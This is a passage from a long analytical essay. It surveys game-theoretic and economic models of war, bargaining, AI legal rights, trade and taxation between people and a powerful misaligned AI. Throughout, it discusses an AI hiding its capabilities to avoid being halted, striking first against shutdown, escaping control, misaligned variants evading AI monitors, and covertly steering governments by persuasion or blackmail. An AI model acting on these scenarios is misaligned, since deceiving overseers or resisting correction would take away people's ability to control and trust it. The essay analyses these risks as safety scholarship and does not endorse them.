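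Uncertainty alone doesn't cause war, because two sides can be equally uncertain and still agree on the odds. Goldstein therefore adds reasons to expect their estimates to differ. An AI might analyse the same evidence differently, and many people might assume that AI systems can only be obedient tools. In the example, people who were certain of winning would expect 85 from war and offer the AI at most 15. The AI would refuse, because it would rather fight than take less than 45.

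Even without a mistake on either side, people might knowingly risk a war if they couldn't tell how strong the AI was. Suppose there is a 70% chance that they face a weak AI, which would win 40% of the time, and a 30% chance that they face a strong one, which would win 70% of the time. War still costs each side 15, so the weak AI would accept 25 and the strong one would insist on 55. If people offer 55, they avoid war and keep 45. If they offer 25, they keep 75 when the AI is weak, and they can expect 0.3 × 100 − 15 = 15 from the war that follows when it is strong:

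0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 15 = 57

The low offer is better for people on average, although it brings a 30% chance of war. Asking the AI how strong it is wouldn't help, since a weak AI would gain 30 by pretending to be strong. Baliga and Sjöström report that when each side knows only its own strength, there may be no split that every possible opponent would accept. In that case, no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace.

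Goldstein suggests better tests of the abilities that would matter in a war, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. He would also like developers to build systems that weigh evidence much as people do. These measures would help most against honest misjudgements. Bluffing is harder to deal with because an AI's reasons to mislead people can change. It gains by looking stronger than it is when it wants better terms today, and by looking weaker when it is waiting for its odds to improve.

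### Deals with an AI that is growing stronger

A deal can also fail when both sides agree on everything, if one of them can't credibly promise to keep it once it has grown stronger. This is a commitment problem. Suppose there are resources worth 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. The AI has a 20% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance next year. A war costs each side 15, and whoever wins this year takes both years' resources. If people fight now, they can expect:

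0.8 × 200 − 15 = 145

If humans wait, they can get at most 100 this year and 25 next year, because by then the AI would rather fight than accept less than 75. That is at most 125 in total, so they do better by attacking now.

The AI would also like to avoid this war, from which it expects only 0.2 × 200 − 15 = 25. If it could bind itself to take just 40 in total, it would be better off by 15, and so would people, who would keep 160. But next year it would have no reason to settle for 40. Since it can foresee the attack, it might strike first or try to hide how fast it is growing.

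Goldstein expects AI power to grow quickly. Larger models trained on more data have improved in fairly predictable ways, but some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AI systems that improve other AI systems could speed up progress. Sudden jumps worry him most, and Baliga and Sjöström's work on rival states explains why. A state can sometimes keep the peace with a rising rival through a series of small concessions, each enough to prevent a fight until the next. This works if the rival's power rises smoothly with what it holds and both sides can keep promises for a short time. When a single concession would make the rival much stronger, no smaller one may satisfy it, and the currently stronger side may prefer to fight rather than make that concession.

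Giving an AI resources to prevent a war can also fail, because they may make it more likely to win one. Baliga and Sjöström call this "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to stay away and made them richer. In one of their examples, restated here for AI, people and an AI can fight over 100 units of resources, and each side loses 10 units by fighting. The AI's chance of winning is 50%, plus 0.4 percentage points for each unit it holds, and it starts with 10 units. People would let it have up to 64 units to avoid a war. With 64, however, its chance of winning would rise to 75.6%, and it could expect 65.6 units from fighting, so it would attack anyway. It would need about 67 units to prefer peace, which is more than people would give.

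If people gave an AI computing power as part of a bargain, it could use that power to plan and fight against them. They would be safer offering something the AI valued but couldn't use against them. If it cared about a particular mathematical problem, for instance, they could offer to work on it themselves. But for many goals there may be no such thing to offer, because the resources that would help the AI achieve the goal would also help it in a war.

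Goldstein sees the same difficulty in the two subjects on which people and an AI would most need to agree, shutdown and self-improvement. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker, and one that is allowed to improve itself becomes stronger, so any compromise on either changes what each side can demand next. He proposes limits on how fast AI systems gain abilities and on using them to improve one another. Developers wouldn't need an AI's agreement if they imposed these limits before it was strong enough to resist, but later they would have to bargain over them.

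Barnett's lawful route to power could still lead to conflict. An AI that becomes rich through honest trade also becomes stronger, and people who foresaw this would have a reason to stop it early. Knowing that, even an AI that wanted only to trade might prepare for a fight.

### Keeping a war limited

If bargaining failed, a war wouldn't have to end in the destruction of one side. Human opponents often fight limited wars because each expects the other to respect certain boundaries. The economist Thomas Schelling called such boundaries focal points. They stand out enough that both sides can settle on them without discussion. Examples include a coastline and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons.

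Goldstein illustrates the choice with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Both prefer a limited war, but in this game each should show restraint only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

He doubts that people and AI systems would share many boundaries. Countries spare each other's civilians partly to protect their own. An AI might have no civilians, cities or territory, so people would have nothing equivalent to spare in return. Many data centres are in or near cities, so attacks on an AI could kill large numbers of people even if both sides wanted to avoid it.

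His remedies would create the missing similarities. Developers could keep military AI systems clearly separate from civilian ones, or people could give AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica. He also revives the published price list that the physicist Leo Szilard proposed for nuclear powers in 1955. Each human city would be paired with a computing cluster, which people would destroy if an AI destroyed the city. The list would work only if the AI couldn't copy itself elsewhere.

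Some of Goldstein's proposals work against each other. He wants AI systems to take part in democratic politics, because democracies rarely fight one another, and he suggests that an AI state could be democratic too. But he also wants AI systems to differ enough in design to have trouble acting together. A state of their own would give them practice in acting together, as well as a government that could negotiate for them. Nobody has tested any of these measures on AI, and Goldstein doesn't give a probability of war.

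### Contract, property and tort rights for AI

Goldstein's remedies also include trade, since an AI has less reason to go to war if it would lose a good trading partner. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), Salib and Goldstein develop this into a legal proposal. They consider AI systems that have their own goals, can anticipate what people will do, and are roughly as capable as humans. Under present law, such a system is property. Its owner can delete it, and will want to if a replacement would be more useful. The AI has strong reason to resist, and the police and the army would back the owner.

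They represent this situation with the following payoffs. Each cell gives the AI's payoff first.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

People and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If people attack, the AI's payoff is 1,000 if it attacks too and zero if it doesn't. If people leave it alone, its payoff is 5,000 if it attacks and 3,000 if it doesn't. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for people, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could each have had 3,000. Laws that punish AI systems for violence wouldn't change this, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing left to lose.

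A right not to be deleted could keep an AI from fighting, but the peace would be fragile. Salib and Goldstein model this right by letting people exploit the AI without destroying it. The AI gets 1,500 if it obeys, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if attacking a peaceful opponent yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, people can't give the AI the 1,000 needed to keep it obedient without ending up with less than 3,000 themselves. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because every improvement in its treatment would leave people with less.

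Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights that companies already have. An AI with contract rights could agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time, and could sue if the other party refused to provide it. It would also need property rights, or its owner could take what it had earned. The right to sue for damage, called a tort right, would stop people from threatening to wreck its hardware unless it accepted worse terms. The two sides couldn't usefully sign a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But they could enforce millions of small contracts, each of which would leave both a little better off.

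In the model, each completed trade gives both sides 3, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack. The model leaves out discounting, which according to the paper would generally just mean more rounds were needed. But with a discount factor of 0.99, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 300, so no number of rounds would be enough. The total exceeds 5,000 only if the discount factor is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade once a day, they must value next year at least about 80% as much as this year, which isn't especially demanding. If they trade once a year, very few agents would be patient enough.

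In the model, an attacker also finishes with 5,000 in total, however much it earned from trade beforehand. This assumption matters if trade might end. In a three-round version in the paper's appendix, each round of cooperation is worth 4 and a successful attack is worth 10. An AI that cooperates throughout gets 12. If it could cooperate twice, keep its earnings and then attack, it would get 8 + 10 = 18. Salib and Goldstein say their result needs trade to continue with no fixed end. Once an attacker can keep its earnings, its choice depends on how much trade still lies ahead. An AI that expected people to have little left to sell within a few years would have less and less reason to keep the peace.

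The assumption that victory brings only a one-time gain is also questionable. In Saklakov's model, an AI that takes over keeps gaining forever, so patience makes it more willing to fight. Salib and Goldstein reach the opposite conclusion because only trade brings continuing gains in their model. An AI that captured the world's factories and power stations would presumably keep using them. A very patient AI would then compare what it gained per round from trade with what it could gain per round by ruling alone, and the 1,667 rounds would be irrelevant. Baliga and Sjöström make a related point about human wars. Patience usually helps opponents who meet repeatedly to cooperate, but when one side can eliminate the other for good, a patient side may consider a single war well worth the losses. The proposal therefore depends on people remaining useful enough that an AI would gain more from trade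 than from sole control. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could remain that useful, even alongside a much more capable AI.

### Whether the rights would be enough

Even if trade is worth more than conquest, rights don't guarantee peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that they turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will and to attack if the other will attack. Suppose lasting trade is worth T to each side, and the AI thinks there is a probability q that people will cooperate. If it cooperates, it expects qT. If it attacks, it expects 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Cooperation is better if:

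q > 1,000 ÷ (T − 4,000)

If trade is worth 5,001, the total from 1,667 trades, the AI should choose peace only if it is 99.9% sure that people mean to cooperate. At 6,000, or 2,000 trades, it needs a 50% chance, and at 10,000 one chance in six is enough. An AI that knows nothing about people's intentions should therefore choose peace only if the two sides can expect at least 2,000 trades. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while people could still get more by exploiting AI systems, so that an AI could treat the sacrifice as evidence that people meant to cooperate.

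They also cite evidence from human conflicts. A review they rely on found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it more plausible that trade can calm a dispute between people. They are weaker evidence about an AI, which wouldn't depend on food or family as voters and soldiers do, and might double in strength while the contracts were still running.

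An AI with rights might spend its earnings on becoming stronger and attack once it could no longer lose. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights a war would come almost at once, so at worst the rights would delay it. But a delay could be disastrous. If people had a 60% chance of winning an early war and no chance of winning a late one, granting rights would help, counting survival alone, only if the peace had more than a 60% chance of lasting. They also assume that the prisoner's dilemma is the right starting point, though they mention other possibilities, including one in which both sides already have reason to cooperate if they trust each other. In that case an early war wouldn't be nearly certain, and making the AI richer could increase the danger.

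To limit this risk, they would attach duties to the rights. AI systems could lose money or the right to trade if they improved themselves without human supervision, bought weapons or sought political influence. The penalty would depend on how much a breach helped the AI escape control, even if it had done no harm yet. They would also deny AI systems a right to privacy or to copy themselves freely. People could also prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would make an attack less attractive even if the system didn't always work. These precautions are sensible, but they would withhold much of what an ambitious AI would most want, so stricter enforcement would leave it with less to gain from peace.

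Laws might also have little effect in a crisis. Salib and Goldstein answer that judges, police officers and company managers mostly follow the law, and that none of them would invent rights for AI on their own in an emergency. This is a good reason to settle AI rights in law beforehand, but a weaker reason to think that a government would respect an AI's property once it believed the AI was about to attack.

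These arguments aren't meant to cover an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself. Goldstein excludes such systems because models of war don't apply to a conflict that one-sided, just as they don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills. Salib and Goldstein write that if the first AI systems considered for rights are already that strong, "We are dead either way." They expect AI systems to spend a long time in the range where rights could help, and think that even a system far more capable than people might still have something to lose. One of Goldstein's readers doubted that this range is wide. If AI systems passed through it in a year or two, people would have to pass laws granting those rights, and show that they would honour them, before most voters saw a need for either.

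## Trade and taxation when AI is far stronger than people

People couldn't threaten an AI that could defeat them with almost no loss, but they might still be useful to it. If it gained more from living people than from the land they occupied, it would have a selfish reason to keep them alive, and perhaps to treat them decently.

### The claim that trade keeps AI peaceful

In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall argued that intelligent machines would prefer to deal honestly. He thought that lying and stealing were profitable only in the very short term, and that an AI with no natural lifespan would have to hide its crimes forever. He also cited World Bank figures showing that natural resources such as farmland account for 26% of wealth in poor countries but only 2% in rich ones, where most wealth consists of people's skills and institutions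 such as the rule of law. A conqueror who seized a rich country's land would therefore miss nearly everything that made the country rich. In 2008 Mark Waser went further, arguing from evolution and human history that greater intelligence brings greater cooperation.

The wealth figures offer limited reassurance because a superintelligence would have its own skills and could run its own institutions. Natural resources might be the only part of a rich country's wealth that it couldn't supply for itself. Hall also conceded that AIs could differ in ability far more than humans do, which might remove the pressure on the strongest to return favours.

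His main economic argument is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, a worker makes one product eight times as fast as his neighbour and another four times as fast, yet saves half an hour a day by trading with him. Yudkowsky works through a similar case in the MIRI essay on sunlight. Two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. One of them, Freedonia, is faster at making both, especially buns.

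| | Hours for 30 hot dogs | Hours for 30 buns | Total without trade | Total with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 18 | 8 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 30 | 20 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia spends 8 hours baking 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, which would have taken Freedonia 9 hours to make. Sylvania spends 15 hours making those hot dogs and gets buns that would have taken it 20 hours to bake.

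Both totals assume that the Sylvanians keep their land and go on working, so the example shows that trade beats no trade, but not that it beats taking the land. Suppose the food, fuel and land that keep Sylvanians working for 50 hours would support Freedonian workers for just as long. Freedonia saves one hour by trading, and could save at most four at any price Sylvania could accept. If it replaced the Sylvanians with its own workers, it would gain 50 hours of labour, enough to make nearly twice as many hot dogs and buns as it originally wanted. Human countries can't easily fill conquered land with copies of their best workers, but an AI could do so wherever it had hardware and power.

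In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) answer arguments like Hall's by saying that an AI might eliminate humans to make room for a better trading partner. They add that an AI could respect everyone's property and still leave people with almost nothing by tricking them into a series of bad trades.

### Human jobs and the price of energy

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, uses comparative advantage to argue that most people could keep well-paid work even if AI were better at every task. In his example, an AI doctor uses one gigaflop of computing power to provide an appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. But the same computing power would produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer. It therefore makes sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to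 see the patient, even though the AI's appointment is worth five times as much. Smith argues that more computing power wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for it.

The argument works because human brains don't run on computer chips, so employing the doctor takes no computing power away from engineering. But people and data centres both need energy and land. In Smith's example, a tenth of a gigaflop of engineering is worth $200, as much as the doctor produces in an hour. If the energy and land that keep her alive for an hour could supply more than a tenth of a gigaflop, they would produce more value in a data centre. She would still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but her wage might not buy enough food, just as the work horses could still do didn't pay for their hay.

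Smith acknowledged this exception when he republished the essay in 2026, adding that it amounts to a case for limiting the land and energy that data centres can use. He expects governments to impose such limits if human lives are at stake. He also doubts that energy will be the main constraint, because the cost of a chip factory has roughly doubled every four years while energy prices have changed little. These expectations are reasonable if people own the AI, as Smith assumes, but an AI that had taken control would decide for itself how much land and energy to use.

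### Four situations in which an AI might hold back

The economist Henry Thompson examines how a superintelligent AI would treat people if it cared nothing for their welfare. In his paper *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (revised June 2026), the AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. He works through four situations. In the first, people can still punish the AI, and in each later one they have less protection.

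If people can punish theft and the AI believes they would, it will buy its zinc rather than steal it. But people will punish a theft only if it harms them more than punishing it would. If a theft does them 10 units of harm and recovering the zinc would do them 20, they are better off tolerating the theft. Thompson accepts this, since societies tolerate some crime for the same reason. However, an AI could exploit this tolerance by splitting a large theft into small ones. Ten thefts of 10 units do as much harm as one of 100, but people who judged each theft separately would punish none of them.

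In the next situation, the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong AIs control other territories. People whose local AI takes everything can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. To keep that production, the local AI takes only part of their output, an arrangement Thompson calls a "market for theft". This competition protects people only if some rival takes less and they can reach it. Farmers can't take their fields with them, and the AIs might agree not to compete.

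If people have nowhere to go, Thompson expects a patient AI to tax them. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson's idea of an encompassing interest, which a ruler has when his own income depends on the prosperity of everyone he rules. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything at once, s what it can take in each later period from people who no longer have much reason to produce, and T what it gets in each period from a tax that leaves them a reason to. If δ is the AI's discount factor, then:

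value of taxing = T ÷ (1 − δ)

value of stealing = S + δs ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that the AI does at least as well by taxing if:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose the AI can steal 100 now and get 5 in every later period, or tax people 30 in every period. It will tax them if δ × 95 ≥ 70, where δ is its discount factor, so δ must be at least about 0.74. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and stealing 145. With a discount factor of 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and stealing 105.

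Thompson thinks a superintelligence would easily be patient enough to tax people instead of stealing everything they have, since it could keep backups of itself and would have most of its existence ahead of it. But an AI that may lose power has less reason to wait for future taxes. Suppose an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 expects a 25% chance in each period that a rival will take its territory and leave it with nothing. It then values the next period's tax at only 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, of this period's, and it does better by stealing everything now. Rivals can therefore make things worse for people who can't move, even though they protect those who can.

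The model also doesn't specify how much the AI would tax. The AI would leave people only what they needed to keep producing, which might be far less than 70. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery, and expects a patient slave-owning AI to provide healthcare and education if they raised output enough. The AI might also commit to a fixed tax rate, because people would invest more if they trusted it to keep to that rate. It would still be dominating people in all these cases, even if it treated them well.

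In Thompson's bleakest situation, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything from people and no interest in what they produce later. If they produce a surplus it will steal it, so they produce only what they need to live on. The AI can then steal next to nothing, leave people alone, or pay in advance for zinc that they haven't made yet. Let E be what it gains from buying the zinc, I what it gains by ignoring people and getting on with something else, and β its discount factor over the wait for delivery. It pays in advance if:

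β ≥ I ÷ E

If E is 50 and I is 40, the AI ignores people unless it is patient enough to have a discount factor of at least 0.8. People it ignores live at subsistence level. Thompson concludes that even a single encounter with an overwhelmingly powerful AI needn't end in robbery, because the AI can't steal goods that don't exist.

This argument is good for refined zinc but poor for ore, farmland or sunlight, which exist whether people work or not. It applies to an AI that wants people's products and can't make them more easily itself. Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI and suggests that people could pay it to reduce the pollution or other damage it caused. The worse the damage, the more they would want to pay. But a self-sufficient AI would have little use for anything people could offer.

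### If the land is worth more without people

In a footnote, Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence would want human labour at all. The AI might be better than people at making zinc, but its time could be worth more spent designing spacecraft. This argument faces the same difficulty that Smith recognised with energy. In the tax example, the AI gets only 5 per period after robbing people, because production collapses, but an AI with robots could use them to work the same land instead.

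Let R be what the AI would get in each later period if it replaced people with machines. R takes the place of s in the tax condition, so with the same values for S and T, taxing is at least as good if:

δ ≥ 70 ÷ (100 − R)

| What the land yields per period without people | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes people |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | None |

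Once machines yield as much as the tax, an AI's patience no longer protects people, and if machines yield more, patience puts people in greater danger. If machines yield 40 per period, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up as much as 1,060 to remove and replace people, while one with a discount factor of 0.5 would give up no more than 80. The difficulty of clearing the land might therefore deter the impatient AI, but almost certainly not the patient one.

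This also explains why Thompson and Saklakov reach opposite conclusions about patience. In both models a patient AI protects its long-run income. Saklakov's AI is under human control and might be shut down at any time, so it protects that income by seizing control. Thompson's dominant AI already has control, so it avoids robbing people because that would destroy a source of future income. A single patient AI could behave as both models predict, by taking control of people and then taxing them carefully until its machines could do better.

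The disagreement matters in practice because some researchers hope to make AI systems safer by giving them goals that concern only the near future. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since a powerful but short-sighted AI would take everything at once. That is a danger if the AI has power anyway, but the researchers intend its short-sightedness to keep it from seeking power, and if that works, people may never face the danger.

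A patient AI can also have reason to cooperate before it has control, if it has a peaceful way to become independent. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues this in reply to Saklakov. An AI that hoped to live in space would depend on human industry while it prepared, and a conflict at that stage could ruin its plans.

Saklakov's formulas can show how much the prospect of peaceful independence matters. Suppose an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 faces a 1% risk of shutdown in each step, but will become independent peacefully after 20 steps if still running. Waiting is worth about 84 steps' worth of reward, compared with about 50 for submitting indefinitely. Seizing control at once is worth 99, minus whatever the AI loses in the attempt. The AI would therefore accept a loss of at most about 15 steps' worth of reward to seize control, compared with about 49 if it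 expected to submit indefinitely. A credible promise of independence would remove much of the incentive to fight, but it wouldn't protect people from the AI afterwards.

### Whether people would be better off than before AI

A peaceful bargain can still leave people worse off than if AI had never existed. In the earlier example of a dispute over resources worth 100, people preferred any share above 25 to war, although they might have held all 100 before the AI arrived. Aydin Mohseni (2026) models this difference in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. Mutualism, a term from biology, is a relationship that leaves both parties better off than their no-interaction baseline, the situation each would be in without the other. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which for people can be much lower than their baseline if the AI can harm them or take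 what they live on.

The model has one unit of resources, all of which people held before AI. They now get a share x and the AI gets the rest. AI also makes resources more productive in human hands. If it makes them four times as productive, then:

people's payoff = 1 − e^(−4x)

Before AI, people's payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. They reach that level again when 4x = 1, so they need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before.

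The AI produces whatever it values in proportion to its capability and its share of the resources. If people get too little to keep working, its output falls to a fraction θ of what it would otherwise be. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence. It ranges from 0, where the AI produces nothing without people, to 1, where losing them doesn't reduce its output.

His first proposition concerns an AI that doesn't care about people. If the AI could produce 60% of its full output alone, human cooperation would add the other 40%, so the AI would give people up to 40% of the resources to keep it. People need only 25% to be as well off as they would be without the AI, so both sides can gain. If the AI could produce 80% alone, it would give people at most 20%, and no bargain could benefit both sides. People would still contribute a fifth of the AI's output, so they would have a comparative advantage and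 probably jobs, but they would be poorer than before AI. The limit depends on how much of its output the AI can produce without people. If that share stays the same, making the AI a thousand times more capable doesn't change the limit.

People's other source of leverage is the damage they could do if bargaining failed. Mohseni measures it as a share of what the AI could produce with all the resources. The AI will accept a bargain that leaves people better off than before only if:

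share people need < value of human cooperation to the AI + damage people could do

A fully independent AI gains nothing from cooperating with people, so a threat would work only if people could destroy more than a quarter of its potential output. Destroying five units would remove half the potential output of an AI with a capability of 10, but only 0.5% for an AI with a capability of 1,000. A threat of fixed size therefore becomes weaker as AI improves. Even if the threat worked, the relationship wouldn't be mutualism, since the AI would be better off without people.

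The second proposition shows that even when a mutually beneficial bargain exists, the parties may reach a different one. If the AI has all the bargaining power, people get the higher of their disagreement payoff and the minimum that keeps them working. Suppose people would lose half their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed, and need only 5% of the resources to keep working. The AI can then hold them to about 9.5% of the resources and half their pre-AI payoff. Even an AI that can't function without people can do this, because people would also lose by refusing to cooperate.

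### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once an AI no longer needs people and they can't do it much damage, it will leave them as well off as before only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents this with a number α between 0 and 1:

AI's payoff = (1 − α) × its own output + α × people's payoff

His third proposition says how large α must be. Moving a little more of the resources to people reduces the AI's output at a rate equal to its capability. When people already have a quarter of the resources, it raises their payoff at a rate of 4 ÷ e, or about 1.47. An AI with all the bargaining power will let them have more than a quarter only if α × 1.47 is greater than (1 − α) × capability, which gives:

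required α = capability ÷ (capability + 1.47)

Mohseni also proves a minimum that holds however bargaining power is divided.

| AI capability | Minimum α under any division of bargaining power | Required α if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.975 | 0.986 |
| 1,000 | 0.9975 | 0.9985 |

The individual numbers mean little because they depend on the units the model uses for the two payoffs, but the trend is more informative. An AI that cared enough about people to maintain their old standard of living at a capability of 10 would let them fall below it at 1,000, even if its values never changed. An AI that cared about a poor measure of human welfare would have to care even more to protect people equally well. If α is 0.9 but the measure gives half its weight to real welfare and half to a constant, the AI behaves as if α were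 about 0.82, which is too low even at a capability of 10.

This result depends on a strong assumption about the AI's goals, which Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. He assumes that the AI can always use more resources and that, as it becomes more capable, the value of an extra unit to the AI grows without limit relative to its value to people. An AI could always want more resources without meeting the second condition. If it valued every doubling of its output equally, giving people a quarter of the resources would reduce its output by the same proportion, and so matter equally to it, however capable it became. The required α in the example would then be about 0.48 at any capability.

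Mohseni tested the model at 16,384 combinations of its parameters. The AI needed an α between 0.9 and 0.9999 at about 42% of them when the value of its goal grew with capability, and at none of them when it didn't. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and aren't probabilities.

Growth could also make people easier to satisfy. If human productivity rose as fast as AI capability, the required α would stay at about 0.73 in a similar example, and people would need an ever smaller share of the resources. Mohseni replies that people will always need some land, food and energy, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use anything. The model's single fixed stock of resources fits Earth better than the solar system, where people need only a tiny fraction of what is available. With the resources of space, an AI would need less concern for people, but it would still need some.

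An AI with a modest goal might still clash with people over control. Mohseni agrees with Matthew Barnett that such an AI would have little reason to harm people who wanted only goods and services. But people may also want to be able to correct it. Suppose they value control as much as consumption, and the AI's goal would be fully met if nobody interfered. If people were certain to use their control to correct the AI, it would need an α of at least 0.67 to accept that control. If they would use it only 10% of the time, 0.17 would be enough. The AI's values therefore need a higher α for it to accept better oversight, even if it wants very little.

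### An independent AI that leaves people alone

One objection is that an AI that doesn't need people could leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything people have, they lose nothing when bargaining fails and keep their old standard of living. Mutualism would have ended, because neither side would be doing anything for the other. Tipler and Svedic expected this outcome.

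For Mohseni, the danger comes from an AI that doesn't depend on people but still wants their resources. It could outbid them for land and energy, as Smith feared, without attacking anyone. Whether an AI would still want those resources depends on whether its goals are insatiable, which Mohseni's model can't determine.

Property law might protect people who had nothing left to sell. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the economist Robin Hanson's hope that people could live on their wealth as pensioners do. Younger workers could band together and take pensioners' savings, but they don't. Mohseni objects that somebody has to enforce the law. If people no longer can, either another AI must do it or the AIs must have an internal constraint that makes them obey. Either way, people would depend on an AI's values. The comparison with pensioners is also weak because workers expect to grow old and want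 the same protection themselves.

### Hidden strength, competing AIs and divided humans

People could try to stop development while AI still needed them. If AI power keeps growing, this plan faces the commitment problem, and Mohseni adds that people may not know when to stop. Suppose they would halt any AI they knew was highly capable. If continuing to run is worth 100 to the AI, and tests catch 30% of attempts to hide its ability, hiding is worthwhile as long as the AI gives up less than 70 to do it. An aligned AI that wants to keep running has the same reason to hide as a misaligned one, so concealment wouldn't reveal whether an AI was misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based only on its capability. The result assumes that highly capable AIs are fairly rare. If they were common, people would have less reason to trust a low score, and the model would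 have no stable outcome of this simple kind.

Even if the first independent AIs cared about people, their successors might not. In another part of the model, AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned variants leave a quarter of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. If misaligned variants lose half their resources when caught, monitors must catch more than half of them to stop them from spreading. The monitors may be AIs from the same population. Suppose they catch 90% of misaligned variants when those are rare, but a smaller share as misaligned AIs replace the monitors. Misaligned variants then die out if they start below about 44% of the population and take over if they start above it.

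This argument depends on its assumption about what makes an AI spread. At present, developers decide which systems to copy, and customers decide which to use. Mohseni's model allows for this by counting a developer's decision to retire a system as a sanction. It treats the process as closer to breeding domestic animals than to natural selection. His result would matter most if AIs controlled enough resources to copy themselves without anyone's approval.

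The model also shows why people may have less leverage than they appear to. In Thompson's trade on credit, people all withhold their output together. If several groups could supply what the AI needs, each would have a reason to undercut the others, until none got more than its disagreement payoff. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of the population controls the AI's chips and their supply chain. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI is about 92% independent, even if the AI doesn't care about the group at all. To do the same, everyone else needs an α of 0.81 when the AI is only 50% independent. The groups differ because the calculation gives everyone else less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict, which seems realistic for people the AI can easily replace.

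Competition between AIs works in people's favour, as Thompson expected. AIs that bid against each other for human cooperation will offer as much as it is worth to them, but no more. That is a fifth of the resources if the AIs are 80% independent of people, and nothing if they are fully independent.

### What divides Thompson and Mohseni

Thompson and Mohseni disagree partly because they ask different questions. Thompson asks whether an AI would take everything, so he counts a stable tax as a relatively good outcome. Mohseni asks whether people would be better off than before AI. When an AI has all the bargaining power but still needs human labour, the two models predict nearly the same outcome, in which the AI leaves people enough to keep them working. This avoids the catastrophe Thompson is concerned with, but people may still have lost most of what they had before AI, which is the comparison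 Mohseni makes.

Thompson and Mohseni disagree about whether an AI would go on needing people. In Thompson's models, an AI that robs people has much less to take later, because nobody else produces what those people produced. Mohseni assumes, without trying to prove it, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. He allows that people might keep finding new tasks that AI needs them for, in which case trade could go on protecting them. Comparative advantage doesn't settle the disagreement, because it guarantees only that people have something to offer, not that it is worth more than the resources they live on.

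This makes the dispute partly empirical. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and electricity behind AI still depends on people, as well as how capable the systems are. A very capable AI would have a strong reason to keep human workers productive if it couldn't mine ore or build a chip factory without them, while a less capable one with robots that could do both might have no such reason.

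## The argument that influence is cheaper than force

An AI that still needed human miners and chip engineers would damage its own supplies by fighting them. It might do better by getting people to do what it wanted while they believed the decisions were their own.

### What quiet steering saves

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that persuasion would let a rogue AI use human labour and industry until robots could do the work. The AI might offer a dictator political or technological advantages in return for policies it wanted, blackmail officials, or sway elections through social media. The most useful policies would be ones that increased its power, such as more data centres and weaker regulation.

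Steering a government provokes no retaliation as long as nobody notices it. It is also easier to reverse than force. An AI can still attack a government after steering it for five years, but it can't easily go back to being a trusted adviser after an attack.

Many human rulers have moved from force towards influence. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) collected data on leaders who held power for at least five years in non-democracies. The share whose governments killed more than ten people a year for political reasons fell from 62% among leaders who took office in the 1980s to 28% among those who took office in the 2000s. The newer autocrats survive mainly by convincing the public that they are competent, and visible violence would spoil that impression. Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew recalled ending student sit-ins by cutting off the schools' water and electricity and telling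 parents that dysentery was about to spread.

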